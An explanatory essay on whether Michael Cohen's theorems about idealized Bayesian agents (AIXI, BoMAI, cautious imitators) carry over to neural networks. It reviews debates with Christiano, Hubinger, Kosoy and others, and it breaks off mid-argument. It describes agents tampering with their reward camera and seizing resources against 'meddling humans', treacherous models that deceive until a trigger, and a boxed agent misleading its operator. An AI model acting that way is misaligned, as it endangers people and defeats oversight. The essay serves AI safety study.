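# Does Michael K. Cohen's theory of idealized agents apply to deep learning?

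## What Cohen's theory says and which agents it describes

Michael K. Cohen is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how very advanced artificial agents would behave. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more reward. Cohen and several co-authors, most often Marcus Hutter, have proved theorems about idealized agents that weigh every hypothesis they hold and plan optimally. These researchers argue that sufficiently advanced agents would seize control of their own reward, probably killing everyone, but that certain unusual designs would be safe.

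Critics reply that the AI systems people build are deep neural networks, which are not agents of this kind. Some say that the theorems hold only in a limit no machine reaches. Others say that training a network does not search through hypotheses as Cohen's agents do, or that a network trained on reward need not pursue reward. The dispute is therefore about how closely a neural network resembles the ideal agent.

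### Bayesian agents and AIXI

A Bayesian agent holds many models of how its environment responds to its actions. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) sets out the standard form. Each model starts with a prior, its weight before any data arrive, and the priors add up to 1. As data come in, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's prior by the probability that model gave to the data, then divides by the sum of these products so that the new weights, the posteriors, also add up to 1.

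A small invented case has three models.

| Model | Prior | Probability it gave to the data | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Model A started with the most weight and predicted badly, but it still has a fifth of it. To choose a plan, the agent calculates each plan's expected reward under all three models and takes the weighted average. Suppose one plan earns 0.9 if B is true and nothing otherwise, while another earns 0.5 whichever model is true. The averages are 0.36 and 0.5, so the agent takes the second plan. An agent that planned only with its MAP model, the one with the highest posterior, would have to break the tie between B and C. If it chose B, it would take the first plan. Some of Cohen's designs plan with only the MAP model, including Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), an agent that maximizes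 only the reward it gets during an episode in a sealed room.

A full Bayesian planner also takes into account what it will learn. It plans over whole sequences of actions and observations, and its later actions can depend on posteriors it does not have yet. It can therefore judge whether information is worth what it would give up to get it, and much of Cohen's argument about reward depends on this.

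Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a model whose prior is zero, because zero times anything is zero. Theorems about Bayesian agents therefore usually assume realizability, meaning that the true model is among those the agent considers and has a prior above zero. Cohen and colleagues make this assumption for BoMAI and acknowledge that the algorithm is "not remotely tractable". To be sure of including the true model, the agent needs an enormous set of models and has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

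AIXI, which Hutter devised, takes this approach to its extreme. It considers every computable model of its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted set. Its prior comes from a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) summarize a model's prior as 2 to the power of minus the length, in bits, of the program that computes it. A model that needs ten more bits than its rival thus starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Because AIXI considers every computable model, realizability holds whenever the real environment is computable. However, no computer can run AIXI, even in principle. AIXI also acts optimally only according to its own mixture of models. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that such an agent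 may never come to act optimally in the real environment if its prior leads it to expect exploration to lose too much reward.

### What gradient descent produces

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers call these numbers weights, but they are unrelated to the weights a Bayesian agent gives its models. Training begins with more or less random values. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats these steps many times, a method called gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a common version of this method makes actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely.

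Training produces one set of weights. The training program doesn't keep a list of rival hypotheses or multiply a prior by a likelihood. A trained network's output can still represent uncertainty, for instance by spreading probability over several possible next words, and the network might do something like hypothesis testing internally. But nobody programmed it to test hypotheses, and a theorem about Bayesian agents does not by itself show that it does.

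Cohen has offered two reasons to expect deep learning systems to resemble his idealized agents, though critics contest both. First, Ebtekar and Cohen regard AIXI as an idealization of large networks' bias toward simple solutions. Second, in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen argued that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that succeeds in unfamiliar settings must be able to work out what earns reward there, whether programmers designed this ability or a search through possible policies happened to find it.

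### The box and the camera

The best-known application of the theory is an argument about reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. They find that the agent can never separate the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, which sets aside the problem of measuring goodness. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn how its actions affect the number.

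At least two hypotheses now explain everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera sees. (Other hypotheses also fit, such as one in which reward equals the number that travels down the wire from the camera.) Whenever the box has shown 0.6, the camera has seen 0.6, and both models have predicted a reward of 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both models by the same factor each time, so an agent that started out favoring the distal model nine to one still favors it nine to one after a million such observations.

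Only an experiment can distinguish the two models. If the agent slips a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward is 1, because it comes through the camera. This refutes the distal model, and no experiment of this sort can refute the proximal one.

To remedy this, the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to signal that this reward does not count. Cohen answered on Hear This Idea that the proximal model needs only a small amendment, so that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He left open whether enough such complications could make the proximal model too unwieldy for an agent to consider.

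Some illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, show why a rational agent would run the test. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, expects a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work, and gives the proximal model a credence of only 10%. If that model is right, showing the camera a 1 would gain an extra 0.4 per step. A test that takes one step loses at most 1, since no reward exceeds 1. It offers a 10% chance of gaining 0.4 on each of the remaining 999 steps, an expected gain of about 40. With fewer than 25 steps left after the test, the expected gain would be smaller than a loss of 1. If the agent's credence in the proximal model were one in a billion, the expected gain would be almost zero even with 999 steps left.

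A sheet of paper would not secure such an agent's reward for long, because people would notice, take it away and switch the machine off. To collect the maximum reward indefinitely, the agent has to make sure that nobody can interfere. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter write that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would act even to cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. It would therefore compete with humanity for all usable energy, and people, who need some of that energy to grow food, would lose.

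The magic box only illustrates the argument, which depends on information about the goal reaching the agent through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, describes an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and that tries gluing a photograph of a smile to the camera. Cohen acknowledged in the interview that an agent convinced of the distal model might also gather power. But it would use that power to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation means making the world better.

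### The six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. The first four lead to the experiment, and the last two lead from the experiment to catastrophe. Cohen defended all six in a prize competition essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022).

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist without being at least as good at guessing where the depression comes from.
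2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen lists this as an assumption, not a truism, because he has himself designed a pessimistic agent that violates it.
3. The agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal model, that is, no built-in tendency to dismiss it before seeing evidence. The assumption probably fails for a program that has only ever seen chessboards, since "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a story about Earth, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that must understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of what the proximal model requires.
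4. The experiment is possible and cheap. A short planning horizon undermines this, because the test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. An agent that no longer sees its rewards cannot run the test at all. Cohen expects such an agent to hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and also working to raise the number on the box.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions. The achievement in question is taking over the infrastructure that people would need to stop the agent. BoMAI's sealed room is an attempt to supply such an argument.
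6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a suboptimal one in a contest that it is possible to win. Here the contest is over resources, and humans are the suboptimal agent. Cohen does not expect other advanced AI systems to protect us, because the strongest agent could offer them maximal reward in return for standing aside.

The six assumptions require an agent to form human-level hypotheses and decide sensibly what to investigate. None of them mentions AIXI or requires an agent to consider every computable model. This makes the 2022 argument harder to dismiss than a theorem about an uncomputable machine, but less rigorous, because each assumption is a judgment about what advanced agents will be like.

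In his essay, Cohen attaches probabilities to these judgments. They are not based on experiments, and he deliberately tilted them toward optimism. They apply to very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to escape the argument. He gave a 40% chance that the assumption of rational learning fails for at least 40% of such agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them. He gave a 25% chance that the assumption about inductive bias fails for at least 35% of them, and a 10% chance that every one of them breaks at least one assumption.

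### Which agents the claim covers

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, in 2024 that the argument concerns "not every possible agent design" and does not predict which agents people will build. It covers agents that plan over the long term in an unknown environment, which they have to model for themselves. That excludes programs such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, because its designers supplied the rules of the game. It also excludes systems that only imitate people, since an imitator has no incentive to gain more power than a person would. In the same conversation, Cohen classed the chatbots of the time as weak reinforcement learners that owed their abilities to imitating human text.

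The agents must also be able to take over the world. Cohen wrote that he does not expect "merely human-level AI" to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to build something more advanced, and he set no limit on how long that might take. When the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested that a milder version of the argument might apply to moderately advanced agents, he doubted it. An agent that cannot take over gets switched off as soon as it does anything that looks bad, so visible misbehavior is a poor way for it to collect reward. Good behavior from a weaker system is therefore compatible with the theory, and on its own is weak evidence of how a system able to take over would behave.

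## The objection that the theorems hold only in an unreachable limit

BoMAI is an attempt to turn Cohen's theory into a safe design, but its safety guarantee holds only in the limit. The proof shows that at some point the agent will probably stop having any reason to seek power in the outside world, but it does not show when. Critics therefore question how useful the guarantee is for a machine that, like every neural network, runs for a finite time on a finite computer.

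### How BoMAI works

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator answers with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining reward is 0. Cohen and colleagues sketch a suitable room, in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two near-vacuums and two concrete shells, and types by blocking laser beams. A rise in pressure in either vacuum erases the computer's memory and sets off explosives.

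BoMAI maximizes only the reward it receives in the current episode. Anything it causes outside the room happens after the episode's last reward, so gaining power there would not increase that reward.

In some episodes, BoMAI lets a second person, the human mentor, pick all the actions while it learns. The more it expects to learn from an episode, the more likely it is to do this. Since it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the probability that it defers to the mentor falls toward zero. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post presenting an earlier version of BoMAI, Cohen called the mentor the human explorer. He explained that an agent curious enough to explore by itself would have to try killing everyone, in case that was "a weird cheat code".

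In all other episodes, BoMAI plans with its MAP model alone. Given realizability, it does at least as well as the mentor in the limit, meaning that for any margin, however small, it falls short by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

### The memory penalty

The MAP model could still be wrong about where reward comes from. In one model, reward is what the operator types. In another, it is the value that a certain memory cell in the computer will hold a year later. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both models predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule can't separate them, just as it couldn't separate the box from the camera. An agent that planned with the second model might trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would lead to the cell being changed.

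Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that favors models that need less memory during an episode. Each model is a program with two workspaces, an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes and one with a fixed number of cells, ℓ, that it can use during an episode. The prior is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, each extra cell halves a model's starting weight. A model in which the outside world stands still during an episode can update its record of that world afterwards, in the unlimited workspace. A model in which the agent's actions change the outside world in time to affect the same episode's rewards has to keep track of that world in the limited workspace.

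Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused in the same episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory during episodes than the true model.

1. The MAP model eventually predicts the consequences of the agent's actual behavior as accurately as anyone could ask.
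2. If β is small enough, the MAP model probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. The chance that the data favor the bulkier models over the truth by a factor of 100 infinitely often is at most 1%. A prior that favors the truth by more than 100 to 1 therefore keeps the bulkier models from returning forever, with a probability above 99%.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign.

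As β shrinks toward zero, the probability that BoMAI settles permanently on benign models approaches 1. BoMAI is "asymptotically unambitious" in this sense. The result doesn't limit how many episodes pass before BoMAI settles on benign models, and for any particular β there may be some chance that it never does. BoMAI may also still deceive or manipulate the operator to get reward, although it has no reason to aim for any particular effect outside.

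### The experiment

To see whether the assumption could be tested, Cohen and colleagues examined a simpler claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. For each task, they took the neural networks that scored above the median and picked the one whose widest hidden layer was smallest. They used that width as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. They excluded tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, which left ten.

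| Task | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Network width does rise with task size, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. Two tasks with 24 variables differ fourfold in width. The programmers chose these widths, and nobody checked whether a narrower network would have done as well. Several of the networks only choose actions or estimate future reward, and don't predict observations. Above all, the assumption is about two models of the same world, one of which tracks more of it, whereas these networks were built for different tasks. Cohen and colleagues "do not claim to settle the matter". They say a more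 relevant test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data for it.

### What happens before the limit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in comments on Cohen's 2019 post. He accepted studying limits in general, but argued that if an algorithm becomes safe only where it also needs an impractical amount of computation, this "undermines the use of the limit as analogy" for what happens in finite time. Cohen agreed with the principle but doubted that needing so much computation was what made BoMAI safe, though he had only informal arguments for this.

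One of Christiano's prize-winning comments showed how late a guarantee that holds in the limit can take effect. The prior in the first version penalized computing time instead of memory. Christiano estimated that simulating the physics of an episode, including the operator, would take at least 10^15 steps, which would cut the true model's prior by a factor of at least e^(10^12). A rival model could avoid this penalty by computing its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table. The prior penalized the length of the program that made the table but not its running time, and a fairly short program can specify an enormous table. Christiano concluded that the time penalty, on which the safety argument relied, would have no effect until N exceeded BB(10^12), where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function.

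None of this made the theorem false. Cohen admitted that he had not noticed how bad the problem was outside the limit, and he changed the prior in May 2019 and again for publication in 2020. The published version leaves part of the prior unspecified because that part doesn't affect the limit, but it could still greatly affect how long BoMAI takes to become safe.

Another participant in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a similar problem with the size of the penalty, pointing out that too harsh a penalty would make the agent useless, too mild a one might make it dangerous, and nobody could safely find the right value by trial and error. Cohen suggested starting with a harsh penalty and gradually excluding the models that did too little computation, until the agent reached human level, but said he needed to think about it more carefully.

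Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the first version in the Alignment Newsletter in April 2019. Shah liked the idea of shutting the operator in with the machine, since an operator who is free to leave gives a boxed AI an obvious way to affect the outside world. But he noted that the theorem "allows for arbitrarily bad behavior early on", even if its assumptions hold. A model that leads the agent into a bad plan will predict the wrong reward and lose weight, so this can happen only finitely many times, but even one bad plan could do irreversible harm. Christiano remarked that safety in the limit is easier to prove than Cohen made it sound if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way.

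Cohen replied that his proof does not depend on the agent trying dangerous plans and learning from them. He also considered letting the human choose every action until the agent's model had become safe. This didn't solve the problem, because extending human control also postponed the point at which the model was guaranteed to predict the agent's own behavior accurately. Cohen and colleagues instead rely on an informal argument that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, and the mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door many times, but they concede that some readers will find it "hand-waving".

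### Replacing the impossible parts

Christiano's second complaint was that BoMAI plans by comparing every possible sequence of actions, which takes about 2^(episode length) model evaluations. With 100 steps and two options at each, that is roughly 10^30 evaluations, or 40 trillion years at a billion per second. BoMAI's actions are strings of text, so it would have far more than two options at each step. Christiano bet that a group of 2^(episode length) humans would be at least as smart as BoMAI. They could match it by carrying out the same search by hand, and would probably think of something better.

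Cohen answered that a practical version would use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences instead of checking them all, or a method nobody had thought of yet. He also expected rough models to be enough. People get by with very crude simulations of one another, so an agent might far surpass people long before its model of the world was close to exact. He added that researchers would have to check whether each approximation breaks the safety result, but he was content to leave that work for later. He thought an approximation would most likely break the result by giving unwanted goal-directed processes inside the system a new opportunity.

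Most of the objection holds even if this last reply is right. The proof covers an agent that finds the exact MAP model among all the candidates and plans perfectly with it. If a search that uses less compute misses the true model, it may select an ambitious one that the prior would have ranked lower. Deep learning replaces the prior, the model search and the planner, so BoMAI's theorem gives no guarantee about a neural network in the same room. The idea behind the room still applies. An agent that cares only about the current episode, and knows that opening the door ends it, has nothing to gain outside, however the agent was produced.

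The objection is weaker against Cohen's argument that advanced agents would seize control of their reward, because that argument doesn't rely on a limit. A single bad approximation can make a safety guarantee fail, but an agent can make many mistakes and still see that an experiment is worth running if it takes little effort.

Christiano's third complaint would remain even with unlimited computing power. The operator rewards answers that look good, which may not be good answers. He thought someone who relied on BoMAI would quickly fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Wei Dai, another prize winner, gave the example of a patient who asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because a patient who was told yes would leave and the rewards would stop.

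Cohen accepted that BoMAI can do only tasks that the operator can judge without leaving the room. But he argued that a bad answer from an unambitious agent is not a catastrophe, so people can test its proposals outside, come back better informed and ask again. He added that they could ask for the strongest argument against an earlier answer. Dai replied that the criticism would be just as optimized to sound convincing, so the operator would have to work through an exponentially growing tree of arguments and counterarguments.

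### An agent outside its world

A broader complaint is that AIXI is uncomputable and treats the world as separate from itself, whereas a real machine is part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Critics say that an agent built like AIXI would be willing to drop an anvil on its own computer, because it gives no weight to the possibility that its thinking happens there.

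Cohen's argument about reward survives part of this criticism, because AIXI can represent the camera and the wire, as the argument requires, since both lie outside its own computation. For the agent's own hardware, Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, an assumption they say all results in computer science share. That assumption is less safe for an agent that might benefit from altering a memory cell than for a program that sorts names, which is why their design puts the computer inside a concrete wall, out of the operator's reach. A neural network on an ordinary server has no such protection.

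Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, has defended AIXI as a valuable "limit point" for systems with bounded resources. He doubts that the particular way a machine copes with limited computation will much affect the important properties of early superintelligences. He also observes that people managed for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from the physical world, and that the standard training of language models doesn't address this problem either. These points suggest that a system can be capable without a correct theory of its place in the world, but they don't establish that theorems about AIXI describe such a system. Wyeth first presented his essay as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement and judged many of the criticisms "roughly correct but insufficiently formal".

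Wyeth and Hutter provide some of the missing formal analysis. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence, whereas ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its set of hypotheses, so realizability fails. Their proofs cover the worst case by letting an adversary choose the actions.

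The test environment is very simple and just returns whatever bit the agent outputs. Even so, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Its probability for the correct next bit keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, so its probability for the whole correct sequence shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for that sequence stays above a positive constant.

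Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. A small repair, rescaling them to add up to 1, changes the result: the agent then learns any computable deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would fail in practice, since it might never choose the actions that would make it fail.

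Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another variant, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. This restores realizability, and an ordinary computer can approximate the agent ever more closely if it runs long enough. But the model still assumes unlimited computation, which they consider a serious limitation.

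## The objection that gradient descent does not search like a Bayesian

Even unlimited computing power would not turn a neural network into one of Cohen's agents, because gradient descent produces a single network, whereas a Bayesian agent holds many models and compares them. This difference matters most for two of Cohen's safety designs, which avoid danger by checking whether plausible models disagree.

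### Two designs that need many models

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter presented the pessimistic agent, a reinforcement learner that plans for the worst case among the models it finds plausible. Suppose it gives 90% of its weight to a model in which a bold plan earns a reward of 1, and 10% to a model in which that plan earns 0. A modest plan earns 0.6 under both. An ordinary Bayesian planner takes the bold plan, which earns 0.9 on average. The pessimistic agent compares the plans' worst outcomes, 0 and 0.6, and takes the modest plan. It also has no reason to slip a sheet of paper in front of the camera, because in the worst case the distal model is true and the test wastes a step.

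The cautious imitator does not pursue reward at all. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed it to act as a human demonstrator would, and to ask the demonstrator for help when its plausible models of that person disagree. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its demonstrator models by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator picked.
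2. It ranks the models by posterior. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

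Suppose one kept model assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator turning left and 30% to turning right, while another assigns 40% and 60%. The imitator turns left with 40% probability, turns right with 30%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 30%. If any kept model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

This veto is Cohen's answer to the inner alignment problem, which is that a training process may select a model with goals of its own. The most worrying case is a treacherous model, which predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs on purpose. Rohin Shah described how Bayesian updating could select one. A model might simulate an alien civilization whose members realize that they are in a simulation and predict accurately until the model has enough weight for them to exploit. Bayes' rule can't lower this model's weight before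 it errs. But if the imitator also keeps the true model, the treacherous one can't make the imitator do anything the demonstrator would never do. An imitator that kept only the MAP model would have no other model to compare it with, so it would never query the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the models the imitator keeps, where w is the true model's prior probability. If w is one in a million and α is 10^-8, that probability is at least 99%. They also prove that the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts.

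In a toy example, the imitator helps a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the travel agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star, with probabilities that depend on the client. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the travel agent, and α is 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the requests, and no client quit. The theorem does not guarantee results this good. If all the models start with equal weight, its upper limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is above 10^50, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The example also guarantees that the true model is in the set. Cohen and colleagues say the main weakness of their results is that they require this, along with the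 difficulty of choosing α.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, showed how many models the imitator might have to keep. He was commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post in which Cohen presented the design. Holtman imagined 10^10 equally weighted policies, one of which is the demonstrator's true policy. All the others copy it perfectly until the demonstrator looks away, then take an action that kills the demonstrator. Every policy predicts equally well until then, so the weights stay equal, and the policy in nth place has 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

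With α at 10^-4, the imitator therefore keeps 10^4 policies. The true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it isn't, the policies that were kept all agree on the fatal action, so the imitator doesn't ask. With α at 10^-11, the imitator keeps all 10^10 policies and asks in time. Holtman accepted that the method works in this case. But nobody could train 10^10 large networks, or run them all before each action.

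### Local search

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who coined the term inner alignment, first objected that Cohen had assumed the entire problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Shah replied that Bayesian updating in Cohen's setup represents the training process, which selects among models and could select one with goals of its own, so the problem remains. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian updating.

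Because gradient descent changes a network in small steps, it reaches only the networks along its path. A true model elsewhere in the space of possible networks doesn't help if the search never reaches it. Hubinger expected developers to prefer local search however much computing power they had, because it is much more efficient. Local search returns the well-performing model that is easiest to find. In Bayesian terms, this is something like the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, so safety depends on the inductive bias not favoring a treacherous model.

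Cohen replied that a learner able to do science must consider any hypothesis that a human could come up with. Even following a conversation can require thinking of two readings of a sentence and asking which one the speaker meant. He argued that local search could not produce human-level intelligence if it stopped at the first model that worked. Hubinger answered that gradient descent only needs to find a network that can do science, just as evolution produced people without being an intelligent predictor itself. Cohen then suggested that a trained network might consider diverse models of the world within a single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output.

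If both of them are right, the hypotheses are inside the network. That is enough for Cohen's argument about reward, which requires only that the agent think of the proximal model and see that it is worth testing. But it is not enough for the cautious imitator, because its programmers must be able to compare the models' predictions and apply the veto. A single network gives them only one set of probabilities, and a treacherous network can consider the true model and still act against it. Hubinger's reply is therefore a stronger objection to the cautious imitator than to the argument that the agent is dangerous.

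Cohen told another commenter that he had solved the problem only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)". His method relies on proven limits on the learning algorithm's errors. He observed that neural networks lack such limits, and suggested that learning algorithms that have them might be a safer basis for advanced AI.

Some of the disagreement is about what "inner alignment" covers. In the comments on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the term should mean only the manipulation of an imperfect search. By that definition, a perfect Bayesian has no inner alignment problem, and if it favors a treacherous model, its designers gave it the wrong prior, data or objective. Demski preferred to include problems with the prior, since in practice the prior and the search blend into inductive bias. His definition suits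 gradient descent better, because nobody writes down a separate prior for a neural network.

### Ensembles as a substitute

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, took a position between the two. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning. By this she meant that it can learn from a reasonable amount of data whenever the truth has a reasonable weight under some rich prior. She considered the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning a separate problem, and saw no sharp division between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

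Kosoy proposed that an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, could stand in for the posterior. Developers could create the ensemble by starting the networks from different random weights, adding noise to the training, or evolving a population of networks. The system would then ask for help whenever the networks disagreed. She acknowledged that this approach would have no formal guarantee.

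Hubinger doubted that the networks would differ enough. He cited evidence that large networks trained in the same way behave very similarly, and that the variation between them shrinks as they grow. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worried that the members of an ensemble would share strange errors because they share an inductive bias, but would still trust an ensemble more than a single network. Cohen agreed that the errors could be correlated. An ensemble whose members all make the same fatal error would fail in the same way as the imitator that kept 10^4 of Holtman's policies, because no disagreement would trigger a question.

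Kosoy also suggested training a network on a huge variety of artificial worlds, rewarding it for accurate predictions and letting it abstain when unsure. Because these worlds aren't real, a treacherous prediction there would do no harm and would reduce the network's reward. Hubinger objected that a capable model would recognize when it had left training. For example, it could wait to make treacherous predictions until someone had factored RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Kosoy replied that a model can't tell the difference if the real world is another draw from the prior that generated the artificial ones. Hubinger agreed that, if realizability is defined this way, the difficulty lay in that assumption, but he seriously questioned whether it could hold in practice.

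### The cost of asking

Paul Christiano objected that even a perfectly Bayesian imitator might have to ask the demonstrator too many questions. In his example, many bad models each err at a different moment, so each requires a separate question, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of bad models. Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad.

Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for a simplified case in which the demonstrator chooses between two actions and never acts at random. Let ε be the total prior of all the malign models and δ a lower bound on the prior of the true model. The system acts alone if the models that predict one action outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, since the malign models cannot then have decided the result. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. While the remaining models have a total weight much greater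 than ε, each question eliminates about half of that weight, so this stage is short. After that, at most about ε/δ models are left, and each question eliminates at least one of them.

Christiano accepted this analysis but thought that ε/δ could easily be 2^100 or more, which is about 10^30. Suppose the shortest treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true model. Adding useless bits to the treacherous model produces around 2^100 treacherous models at least as simple as the true one. If the models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising.

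Cohen gave two main answers. First, a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so he expected the part that works out the truth to be a shorter program on its own. Christiano pointed out that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Second, Cohen argued that treacherous models would tend to err at the same few important moments, so one question could expose many of them. Christiano thought that competent models would choose moments when a question was unlikely. Cohen replied that no such moment exists while the imitator keeps the true model, because the error creates the disagreement that triggers the question.

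That reply protects the demonstrator but doesn't remove the drawback. If 2^100 treacherous models outrank the true one, α has to be below about 2^-100 for the imitator to keep the true model, and the imitator then has to keep all the treacherous ones too. The outcome depends on whether treacherous models are simpler than the true one, and neither side had more than informal arguments about that.

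### A test on a language model

The 2021 exchange contained no experiments on neural networks. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues tested whether a language model has a weakness they had proved that a Bayesian imitator has. They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a bias toward short programs.

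Developers commonly train a base model to predict human text and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. To prevent strange behavior, they penalize the new policy for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new policy gives its own behavior and the probability the base model gives that behavior. It is measured in nats, and ten nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000.

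An agent that stays close to a base model trained to imitate people does not necessarily stay close to the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that also takes it 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the base model, has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the people.

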